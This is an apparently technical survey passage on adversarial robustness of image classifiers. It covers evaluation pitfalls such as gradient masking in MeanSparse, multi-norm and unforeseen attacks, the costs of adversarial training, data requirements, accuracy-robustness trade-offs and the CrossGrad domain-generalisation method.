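*MeanSparse* (2024) shows that measured robustness can be inflated even for models that satisfy the rules. It adds an operation before every activation function of an adversarially trained network. In each channel, the operation blocks variation within a set number of standard deviations of the channel's mean. This reduces the effect of small perturbations, but it also makes the output constant within that band, so the derivative there is zero. Under AutoAttack, the operation seemed to raise the best model's robust accuracy by 1.57 points. Under Auto-PGD with BPDA, which replaces the flat part with a differentiable approximation, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.61 points. On RaWideResNet-70-16, a gain of 1.01 points became a loss of 2.13.

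The result for Stable Neural ODE fell by 7 points when an attacker computed the perturbations on the ordinary network underneath it. A lead of a point or two under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a new component improves robustness, unless someone has also attacked that component directly.

Small test samples can also mislead. A tutorial on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page tests an adversarially trained model on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model's accuracy is 58% under PGD and 52% under two of AutoAttack's four components, but 59.5% under the full AutoAttack suite on all 10,000 test images. The standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 images and half a point with 10,000.

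ImageNet results have improved even faster, helped by larger models and more data. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, compared with the 33.4% its developers had reported. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) used a very large vision transformer and the DataComp-1B image collection to beat the previous ℓ∞ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. Wang also improved the ℓ2 record by 14.2 points and the ℓ1 record by 12.9. Later in 2024, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodriguez-Munoz gave 56% as the state of the art for training with three-step PGD.

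### Perturbations outside the training set

All the CIFAR-10 figures above apply to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The simplest test beyond that limit is to repeat the attack at several larger values of ε. Accuracy should fall steadily and reach zero once ε is large enough to erase the image. If it levels off before reaching zero, the attack is failing, as Athalye and colleagues point out. The full curve also helps compare models, because a model that is more robust than another at 8/255 may be less robust at 16/255.

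#### Other norms and rotations

Changing all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.0314 × √3,072, or 1.74, more than three times RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But the ℓ2 limit lets an attacker change a single input by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the ℓ∞ limit allows. Neither limit allows every perturbation the other does, so training against one does not cover all the perturbations allowed by the other.

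Rotation takes an image outside both sets. Turning a CIFAR-10 image by 5 degrees moves a point 14 pixels from the centre by about 1.2 pixels, which can change a pixel at a sharp edge from black to white. A tester doesn't need gradients here, because an angle and two shifts describe the whole transformation. Combining 31 angles with seven horizontal and seven vertical shifts gives 1,519 versions of each image, and the model passes only if it classifies all of them correctly.

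In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that robustness to one type of perturbation can conflict with robustness to another. In their mathematical model, one feature predicts the label well and many others each predict it slightly. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all the weak features a little, enough to reverse their combined evidence, so a robust classifier should rely on the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on the strong feature, so a classifier robust to that attack should rely on the weak ones instead, and no classifier can do both.

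They found similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where models trained on several types of perturbation were less robust to each type than models trained on that type alone. On MNIST, training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy against all three, partly because of gradient masking.

Training can combine several attacks by averaging their losses or by using only the most damaging attack for each image. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* describes a method that tries one step for each norm at every PGD iteration and keeps the step that raises the loss most. All of these methods need a list of attacks in advance.

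#### Attacks unknown during training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measures how well models withstand attacks they were not trained on. It introduces four new attacks, in which the attacker controls simulated fog or snow, a striped texture or the values inside a JPEG file. Its score divides a model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of models trained on that attack, with both averaged over several attack strengths. If the models trained on the attack average 60% and the tested model averages 30%, the score is 50 out of 100. Training on one or several types of distortion did not reliably protect a model from the others. Results for the usual ℓp attacks were closely correlated, so adding another norm to a test may reveal less than adding a different kind of attack.

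Later benchmarks cover many types of attack. Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues' *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but against the worst attack the models did worse than random guessing. The strongest settings may partly explain this result, since the worst case over 180 settings depends heavily on how strong the attacks are allowed to be.

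Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness across norms. This is a single result from the developer of the testing tool, but the gap is large enough to make an average misleading. For example, a model with 70%, 60% and 20% accuracy under three attacks averages 50%, but an attacker who can choose among them would reduce its accuracy to 20% or less.

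In a 2025 paper on continual robust training, Dai and colleagues studied attacks that appear over time. Their method trains the model on each new attack as it becomes known and penalizes changes in the model's output scores, which helps it stay robust to earlier attacks. They tested more than 100 combinations of attacks. Talluri notes that such training offers no guarantee against kinds of attack it never covered. Robustness to conditions not chosen to fool the model, such as fog, noise and new domains, needs a separate test.

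### A checklist applied to a recent claim

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that their network reached 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. This is higher than the leading figure on RobustBench. The network's clean accuracy is 86.81%. It consists of simulated oscillators that pull one another towards a consistent state, and it learns to predict one altered view of an image from another before it learns the labels.

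| Check | Result for this network |
|---|---|
| Does the claim state the norm, ε and the attacker's knowledge? | Yes: ℓ∞, 8/255 and access to the weights |
| Did it face all of AutoAttack? | No. The oscillators start from random states, so the test used the version for random models, with two attacks and 20 averaged gradients |
| Do more attack steps lower accuracy? | Yes, from 79.80% after 10 PGD steps to 76.10% after 100 |
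| Do white-box attacks do more damage than Square Attack? | Yes: Square Attack leaves 81.81% |
| Do white-box attacks do more damage than transferred ones? | No: examples made on a ResNet-50 leave 70.59% |
| Does accuracy reach zero at a large ε? | Unknown, since all the ℓ∞ tests used 8/255 |
| Does it resist another norm? | At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, PGD leaves 82.11% and transferred examples leave 78.52% |
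| Did anyone design an attack for this defence? | Only to the extent of averaging over the random states |

The transfer result matters most because an attacker with the network's weights could also use the ResNet-50. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, which is below RobustBench's leading figure. It might be lower still if an image counted as broken when any of the attacks succeeded. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the result, and they present the RobustBench figures only as context. Their comparison also lists MeanSparse at 75.28%, without the correction to 73.10%. The best earlier randomised defence they cite, at 71.29%, cleans images with a diffusion model. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that the robustness of such defences collapses when the attacker computes the gradients correctly.

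An accuracy near 70% without adversarial training would still be remarkable, since an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.31% in the same study. Two further tests could show how much of that robustness is real. The first is to run all four AutoAttack attacks on a version that Habibi and colleagues trained without random states, which had 76.81% robust accuracy in their evaluation. The second is to test the robust network on adversarial examples made for another version, which has four-dimensional oscillators instead of two-dimensional ones. That version had 92.06% clean accuracy but only 0.03% under attack, so gradient attacks clearly work on it, and its adversarial examples may transfer to the robust network better than those from a ResNet-50.

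## What adversarial training costs in computation, data and accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its clean accuracy is 93.7%, well below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier. Adversarial training usually requires more computation and data and lowers clean accuracy, but the size of these effects depends on the attack used in training, the data available and the choice of ε.

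### Counting the passes

At each layer of a network, a backward pass computes two gradients, one for the layer's weights and one for its input, which the previous layer needs. Each gradient takes about as much computation as the layer's forward pass. A full backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, and a standard weight update, which requires one of each, takes about as much as three forward passes.

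Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, give the usual rule that training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as standard training. The rule overcounts slightly, because an attack step needs only the gradient for the image and can skip the gradients for the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues allow for this in their count for ten steps with the TRADES loss:

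| Part of one update | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Prediction for the clean image, for use in the attack | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and half a backward pass | 20 |
| Predictions for the clean and perturbed images in the loss | 2 |
| Full backward pass through both predictions | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The total is nine times the computation of a standard update. By the same count, ten-step PGD training without TRADES would take 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times the computation of a standard update.

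### Free and one-step training

The backward pass that updates the weights can also produce the image gradient at almost no extra cost. Shafahi and colleagues use this in a method they call "free" adversarial training:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed batch, and keep both gradients.
2. Update the weights with one gradient, and move the perturbation by ε along the sign of the other, clipping it to the limit.
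3. Repeat with the same batch, m times in all, then start the next batch from the current perturbation.

They divide the number of epochs by m, so the total number of updates stays the same. Each perturbation is slightly out of date, because its gradient comes from the weights before the update. Repeating a batch too often also hurts learning, and with large m, accuracy falls sharply even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, eight repeats worked well:

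| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

Free training also made adversarial training on ImageNet practical for small groups. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network with 40% robust accuracy in about two days on four graphics cards, whereas two earlier projects had used 53 and 128 cards.

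Wong and colleagues then reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, using FGSM with a random start. Free training had taken over ten hours to reach the same level. Most of this speed-up did not come from the one-step attack, however. Wong and colleagues also used a smaller network, 16-bit arithmetic for part of the computation, and a learning rate that rises and falls once over a short run. When they gave the other methods the same advantages, the times to reach 45% were much closer:

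| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |

An epoch of free training takes about as long as a standard one. The FGSM epochs took 1.9 times as long as standard ones and the seven-step epochs 8.0 times as long, which fits the K + 1 rule. But free training needs many more epochs, so it finished no sooner than PGD.

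On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, the one-step method took 12 hours and free training took 52. Both reached 43% robust accuracy, but the one-step method had lower clean accuracy, at 60.9% against 64.4%. One-step training also risks catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a newer fast method, still uses free training and FGSM training as baselines.

These times are for roughly the robustness that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017. Going much further has taken more data.

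### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a dataset can be large enough to learn an accurate classifier but far too small to learn a robust one. Their main model has two classes whose typical inputs are exact opposites, and each example is its class's typical input plus random noise.

Suppose that inputs have 10,000 features, each with a typical value of +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner sees one labelled example and uses its values, multiplied by the label (1 or −1), as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new input, the typical values contribute 10,000 to the score in favour of the correct class. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

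An attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower that score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise and average about 4.1 in size, so the attacker can subtract about 20,300, and the attack succeeds on nearly every input. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in each weight shrinks from 5 to 0.5 and the average size of the weights falls to about 1, so the attacker can subtract only about 5,000. The random part of the score also shrinks, to about 560, and the attack fails on practically every input.

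For data of this form, when one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, a robust one needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, where d is the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is close to the minimum. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm can produce a classifier that does much better than guessing under attack.

Their second model shows how much the form of the data matters. Every feature is +1 or −1, and noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value removes the perturbation completely, so it needs no more examples than an ordinary one. MNIST is similar because its pixels are mostly black or white. Adding a rounding step to an ordinary MNIST network gave nearly the best robustness at the time for ε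 = 0.1.

CIFAR-10 images have no such shortcut. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide network that fitted its training images even under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. They suspected that 50,000 training images might be too few.

### Unlabelled and synthetic images

The additional examples do not need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved this for the first model of Schmidt and colleagues in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). A classifier trained on the few labelled examples is accurate enough on clean inputs to label most of the unlabelled examples correctly. Averaging many of these examples cancels the noise almost as well as if every label were correct.

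Their method, robust self-training, applies the same idea to neural networks. The developer trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and then runs adversarial training on both sets. With 500,000 extra images for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 55.4% for TRADES alone to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 images and gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

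The extra images must be relevant, however. In the mathematical model, if only half of the unlabelled examples belong to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total. For CIFAR-10, researchers chose the extra images from a huge collection of small pictures by taking those that a classifier scored highest, so each further image was less likely to fit one of the ten classes. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.83 points of robust accuracy, but increasing it to a million added nothing further.

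Image generators can supply far more relevant pictures. To measure how much these help, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images each. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. The final loss closely followed the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E stays whatever the size of either, although it is lower when the synthetic images are closer to real ones.

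The formula gives the network and dataset sizes that make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. With good synthetic images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so with a hundred times as much computation, each should be ten times as large. By this standard, the previous record holder was too big for the amount of computation used to train it. Using the same amount, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with less than a third as many weights and reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about a point higher. Another of their networks reached 71.7% without training on any real CIFAR-10 training images.

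Bartoldson and colleagues used 6,000 times as many synthetic images for their best model as there are images in CIFAR-10's training set. They repeated some of the synthetic images and mixed in one real image for every seven synthetic ones.

### A ceiling near 90%

Because of the constant E, the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the network and dataset become. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024. This is about a billion times the computation used for their best model, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It also assumes that training methods don't improve. The researchers call for better algorithms and network designs instead of more scale.

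They attribute the ceiling to attacked images that no longer match their labels. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members classified these images and, on average, chose the original label for about 64% of them. If people classified the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

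The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. For these, no person gave the original label with high confidence, and at most one of four raters (the three people and GPT-4) gave it at all. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the image into one of a different object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%.

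The two figures of about 90% are strikingly close, but three raters from the same team are a small sample. The raters also made mistakes on the unattacked versions of these images, so the attack does not explain the whole shortfall.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, also found that scale improves robustness slowly, but they measured a different kind of robustness. They tested 36 image models, most without adversarial training, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks included coloured noise, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and artistic versions of the same object. The attacks did not use gradients and had no limit ε.

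Zimmerli and colleagues found that ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' average success rate by 3.2 percentage points, while ten times as many weights lowered it by 13.4. Models with more training data also tended to be larger, so the first figure partly reflects model size. The most robust model was trained on a carefully selected dataset and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images. Like Bartoldson and colleagues, they found that the quality of the data matters as well as the quantity. Their results do not show how much ordinary data would help a network withstand PGD.

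### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no amount of data can remove the loss of clean accuracy. Like the later model of Tramèr and Boneh, the task has one strong feature and many weak ones.

The label is +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite 5% of the time. Each of the other features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1. With 10,000 such features and averages of ±0.03, a single feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

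An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. A classifier that relies on these features is wrong 99.9% of the time under this attack. One that uses only the first feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.06 hardly affects a value of 1 or −1.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. In 5% of clean inputs, the first feature points to the wrong label while the weak features, taken together, nearly always point to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on only 1% of inputs, so it can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label everywhere. The first feature is still right for 95% of inputs, but these look just like the earlier conflicts, so the classifier again follows it at most a fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy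 is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. (In the remaining 5%, all the evidence favours the wrong label, and a classifier that answered against it would lose more clean accuracy than it gained in robustness.)

In this task, if the first feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is e, robust accuracy is at most e·p/(1 − p). When p = 0.95, raising clean accuracy from 95% to 96% lowers the maximum robust accuracy from 95% to 76%.

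### Whether real images force the same choice

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between every CIFAR-10 training image and the nearest image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 brightness levels, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most eight. Classes in MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet were also separated by more than twice the usual ε, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

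If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can measure the distance from an input to each class and choose the nearest. No perturbation smaller than r can bring the input closer to another class, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to all such perturbations. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

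Their proof assumes a classifier built with knowledge of every image in each class, so it does not show how to learn such a classifier from 50,000 examples. Separation is also a weak condition, since an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 requires a large difference in only one pixel. The study by Bartoldson and colleagues also suggests that an attacker can make a test image look like a different object to people even when it is far from test images of other classes.

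Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods, which fit the training images much better than new ones. On CIFAR-10, their PGD-trained network had 99.8% clean accuracy on training images but 83.5% on test images, a 16-point gap, compared with 6 points for standard training. Dropout sometimes helped. With TRADES on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. It also raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points with PGD training on CIFAR-10, but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

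*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that limited data can cause the loss of accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists. Its example is a linear model that predicts a number from three features. Suppose the true weights of the first two features are 1 and 0, and the only training example has zeros for both. If training picks the smallest weights that fit this example, it sets both to 0, so the first weight is off by 1 and the second is correct.

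Suppose we now add a second, correctly labelled example in which the first two features are both 1. Their weights must then add up to 1, and the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first in the test data, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25, or 2.75, so the correct extra example has made the model worse. The problem would disappear with enough varied examples, because the learner would find both weights exactly.

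Consistent with this explanation, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as they used more labelled images. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when the whole dataset was available.

The two findings may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a mathematical study by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, more data first widens the gap and then closes it. If the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, the gap never closes. The invalid images found by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that ε = 8/255 is that large for at least some CIFAR-10 images.

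Robust self-training puts the limited-data explanation to a practical test. Raghunathan and colleagues used the 500,000 unlabelled images of Carmon and colleagues:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with the unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with the unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images improved the PGD-trained network on both measures. They also improved the standard network, so the fair comparison is between the standard network's 96.4% and the PGD-trained network's 91.8%. The gap narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6.

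The conflict also depends on the kind of perturbation. When the same researchers trained a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, its clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### The measured loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what the same network would achieve with standard training. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, first for all models with a similar ordinary network to compare with and then only for those with an exact match:

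| Dataset and limit | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Loss, similar network | Loss, exact match only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The accuracy loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes but no more training images than CIFAR-10. The average losses are larger, from 7.7 to 29.5 points, when measured against the best ordinary classifier of any design, but those figures also include the benefits of better architectures.

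About half of the comparisons use a different network as the standard-trained baseline, because nobody has published the accuracy of the same network with standard training. For example, Bunzel compares an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 with a much smaller WideResNet-40-8 that had standard training. This may understate the loss in accuracy, since a larger network with standard training would probably be more accurate. Some robust models were also trained on extra images that the baseline didn't have, which hides part of the loss.

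Newer robust models lose less clean accuracy. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year covered. Bunzel argues that a company may accept a loss of 2 percentage points as insurance against attacks but find a loss of 10 points unacceptable.

An average may also not show where the errors fall. A ten-class model that loses 8 points overall may have lost 8 points in every class, or 2 points in nine of them and 62 in the tenth. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes two studies in which adversarial training made accuracy and robustness uneven. One found differences between classes, and giving the weaker classes more weight in the loss function lowered overall performance. The other found severe disparities between groups of data. Developers should therefore compare a robust network's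 clean and robust accuracy on each class with an ordinary network's before deploying it.

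## Perturbing inputs along the domain classifier's gradient

In CrossGrad, Shankar and colleagues perturb each training image along the domain classifier's gradient and keep its label. The perturbation makes the font harder to recognise, but the label classifier must still predict the same label, so it should depend less on the fonts in its training set.

### Domains as continuous features

A list of font names contains no information about fonts not on the list. Shankar and colleagues therefore assume that every domain corresponds to a set of continuous features, g. For fonts, these might be slant and ligature size, and for speakers, pitch, speaking rate and loudness. In their model, the domain d produces g, and g and the label y together produce the input x. For example, a font determines the slant, and the slant and the letter determine the pixels. The training data contain x, y and d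 but not g, and only x is available at test time.

The method also needs the training domains to cover the range of these features:

distribution of g over all domains ≈ distribution of g over the training domains.

If the training fonts have slants between 0 and 20 degrees, a new font with a slant of 15 degrees fits this assumption and one with a slant of 40 degrees does not. A developer cannot check the assumption from the training data alone, because it concerns fonts that are not in that data.

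Under this assumption, the ideal way to enlarge the training set would be to infer g for each image, replace it with a random value from the same distribution and redraw the letter, producing the same A in many invented fonts. In practice, a network can only estimate g, and its estimate may contain information about the letter, so a large change in g could turn the A into something else. Shankar and colleagues therefore make a small change to the pixels instead.

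### The two updates

CrossGrad trains two networks side by side. The label classifier predicts the letter. The domain classifier estimates g from the image and uses the estimate to predict the font. In the pseudocode below, L is the label loss with weights θ, and D is the domain loss with weights φ.

```
start with random weights θ and φ
for each batch of images x with labels y and domains d:
    x_dom ← x + ε₁·(gradient of D(φ, x, d) with respect to the image)
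    x_lab ← x + ε₂·(gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to the image)
    θ ← θ − η·(gradient of (1 − α)·L(θ, x, y) + α·L(θ, x_dom, y)
               with respect to θ)
    φ ← φ − η·(gradient of (1 − α)·D(φ, x, d) + α·D(φ, x_lab, d)
               with respect to φ)
```

Each network trains on clean images and on images perturbed with the other network's gradient, which gives CrossGrad its name. The weight α sets the share of perturbed images. It can differ between the networks, but Shankar and colleagues used one value for both and chose it on validation domains. Unlike FGSM and PGD, CrossGrad adds the gradient without taking its sign or projecting the result, so ε is a step size and not a limit on the perturbation.

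The label classifier also receives the estimate of g, combined with the output of one of its later hidden layers. Shankar and colleagues include it because domain information can help, just as knowing that a writer slants every letter makes an ambiguous stroke easier to interpret. The domain network therefore also has to run at test time, when it must estimate g for a font it has never seen.

CrossGrad updates each of its two networks on a clean and a perturbed batch, and the backward passes on the clean batch can also supply the image gradients. So if the networks are the same size, training takes about four times as much computation as standard training. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023), a doctoral thesis by one of CrossGrad's developers, reports times that fit this estimate. CrossGrad took three to four times as long as another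 method, CSD, which took 1.1 times as long as standard training.

### An illustration with shape and slant

An invented example with two input features, letter shape and slant, shows how the two gradients differ. The input (1, 1) is an italic A, and both its label (A) and its domain (italic) are +1. The label classifier has weights (2, 1), so it relies partly on slant. The domain classifier has weights (0, 3), so it relies on slant alone. Both use the logistic loss, and each perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.5.

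The label loss rises fastest when both features fall in proportion to the weights 2 and 1, which gives the input (0.553, 0.776). The domain loss rises fastest when only the slant falls, which gives (1, 0.5). The table shows the label loss on each input and the direction of the label classifier's next weight update:

| Perturbation | Input | Label loss | Weight update, proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
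| None | (1, 1) | 0.049 | (0.047, 0.047) |
| Along the label gradient | (0.553, 0.776) | 0.142 | (0.073, 0.103) |
| Along the domain gradient | (1, 0.5) | 0.079 | (0.076, 0.038) |

Training on the clean input raises both weights equally. Perturbing the input along the label gradient weakens the shape more than the slant, because the classifier gives shape more weight, so the update then raises the slant weight more. Perturbing along the domain gradient halves the slant and leaves the shape intact, so only this update raises the shape weight more. With α = 0.5, CrossGrad would average the clean and domain-guided updates, giving (0.062, 0.043).

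In this example, the perturbation along the label gradient is more damaging (a loss of 0.142 against 0.079), while the perturbation along the domain gradient is closer to a change that a different font would be likely to make. A single update on a single example does not determine what weights a trained classifier would have.

The benefit disappears if the domain classifier has the weights (2, 1). Both gradients then point the same way, so the label classifier trains on the same input as in adversarial training. Shankar and colleagues describe this as one end of a range. If every A in the training data were italic and every B upright, predicting the font would be the same task as predicting the letter, and CrossGrad would reduce to adversarial training. At the other end, where label and domain are completely unrelated, the researchers expect removing the domain information to work well. They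 designed CrossGrad for the cases in between.

### Why the domain classifier trains on perturbed inputs

Label-perturbed inputs are meant to keep the two directions distinct. The domain classifier is trained to predict the same font after the image has changed in the direction that most affects the letter prediction, which should reduce its reliance on features that identify the letter.

In the example above, suppose the domain classifier starts with weights (2, 1) and trains on the label-perturbed input (0.553, 0.776), which is still italic. Its update is proportional to (0.073, 0.103), so its weight on slant rises more than its weight on shape. The clean input would have raised both equally. As the domain classifier relies more on slant, its gradient turns away from the label gradient.

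Shankar and colleagues report that training the two networks together in this way worked better than training them independently, but they give no figures for the comparison. As further evidence, they plot g for rotated digits, where the domain is the angle of rotation. Images of different digits did not form separate clusters, which suggests that g contained little information about the label. They attribute this to the cross-training but show no matching plot for a domain classifier trained without it.

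Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), two of whom had worked on CrossGrad, argued in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* that cross-training may not be enough when the features that identify the label also identify the domain. In their simple model, one feature has the same relation to the label in every domain. A second feature is the label multiplied by a number that varies between domains, from −1 to 2. Because that number is positive on average, standard training gives the second feature some weight, although a classifier meant for new domains should ignore it. In a simulation with ten domains, the weights on the first and second features were in the ratio 1 to 0.2.

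Both features also contain noise, and the amount differs between domains, so the reliable feature helps to identify the domain and the domain gradient changes it too. Piratla and colleagues concluded that a classifier trained on such perturbations would put less weight on the reliable feature. In the illustration, a domain classifier with weights (3, 0) would produce the input (0.5, 1) and an update proportional to (0.060, 0.119), which strongly favours slant.

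The 2020 simulation did not include CrossGrad, so it did not test the objection. Piratla's thesis later plotted CrossGrad on data from the same kind of model, with two training domains. The perturbed examples spread mainly along the unreliable feature, and the resulting classifier was closer to the ideal one than the classifier from standard training was. The outcome probably depends on how much domain information the reliable feature contains compared with the unreliable one.

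### From domain features to pixels

CrossGrad's model concerns changes in g, but the algorithm changes pixels. Shankar and colleagues connect the two with the Jacobian J, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each feature in g changes with each pixel. For a small change Δx in the pixels,

Δg ≈ J·Δx.

The desired change in g is a step along the gradient of the domain loss with respect to g. Finding the pixel changes that produce this step would require inverting J, but J has no ordinary inverse because an image has far more pixels than g has features.

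Engineers face a similar problem with robot arms, where they know how the hand should move and need to find the joint movements that would achieve it. One solution minimises the squared distance between the current and the desired position by gradient descent. Its first step is proportional to Jᵀ·Δg, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J and Δg is the desired change. If Δg points along the gradient of D with respect to g, the chain rule gives

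Jᵀ·(gradient of D with respect to g) = gradient of D with respect to x.

Adding the pixel gradient is therefore the first step of a search for an image with the desired domain features.

It is only a first step, and the features may not change in the intended proportions. Substituting the pixel change into the formula for Δg shows that the features change by ε·JJᵀ times the gradient with respect to g. Suppose slant changes by 2 for each unit of one pixel, stroke width changes by 1 for each unit of another, and the desired change is (1, 1). The pixel gradient is then (2, 1), and the features change in the ratio 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. The proportions match exactly only for special maps from pixels to features, such as one whose Jacobian is orthogonal.

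A small enough step still raises the domain loss whenever the pixel gradient is not zero. But g is the network's own estimate, and the Jacobian argument does not show that the altered pixels look like a real font or that the letter stays the same. CrossGrad relies on small steps and cross-training for both.

### When the domain classifier is confident

Because CrossGrad adds the raw gradient, the size of the perturbation depends on how certain the domain classifier is. Croce and Hein write the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

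−(1 − p)·∇z + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ,

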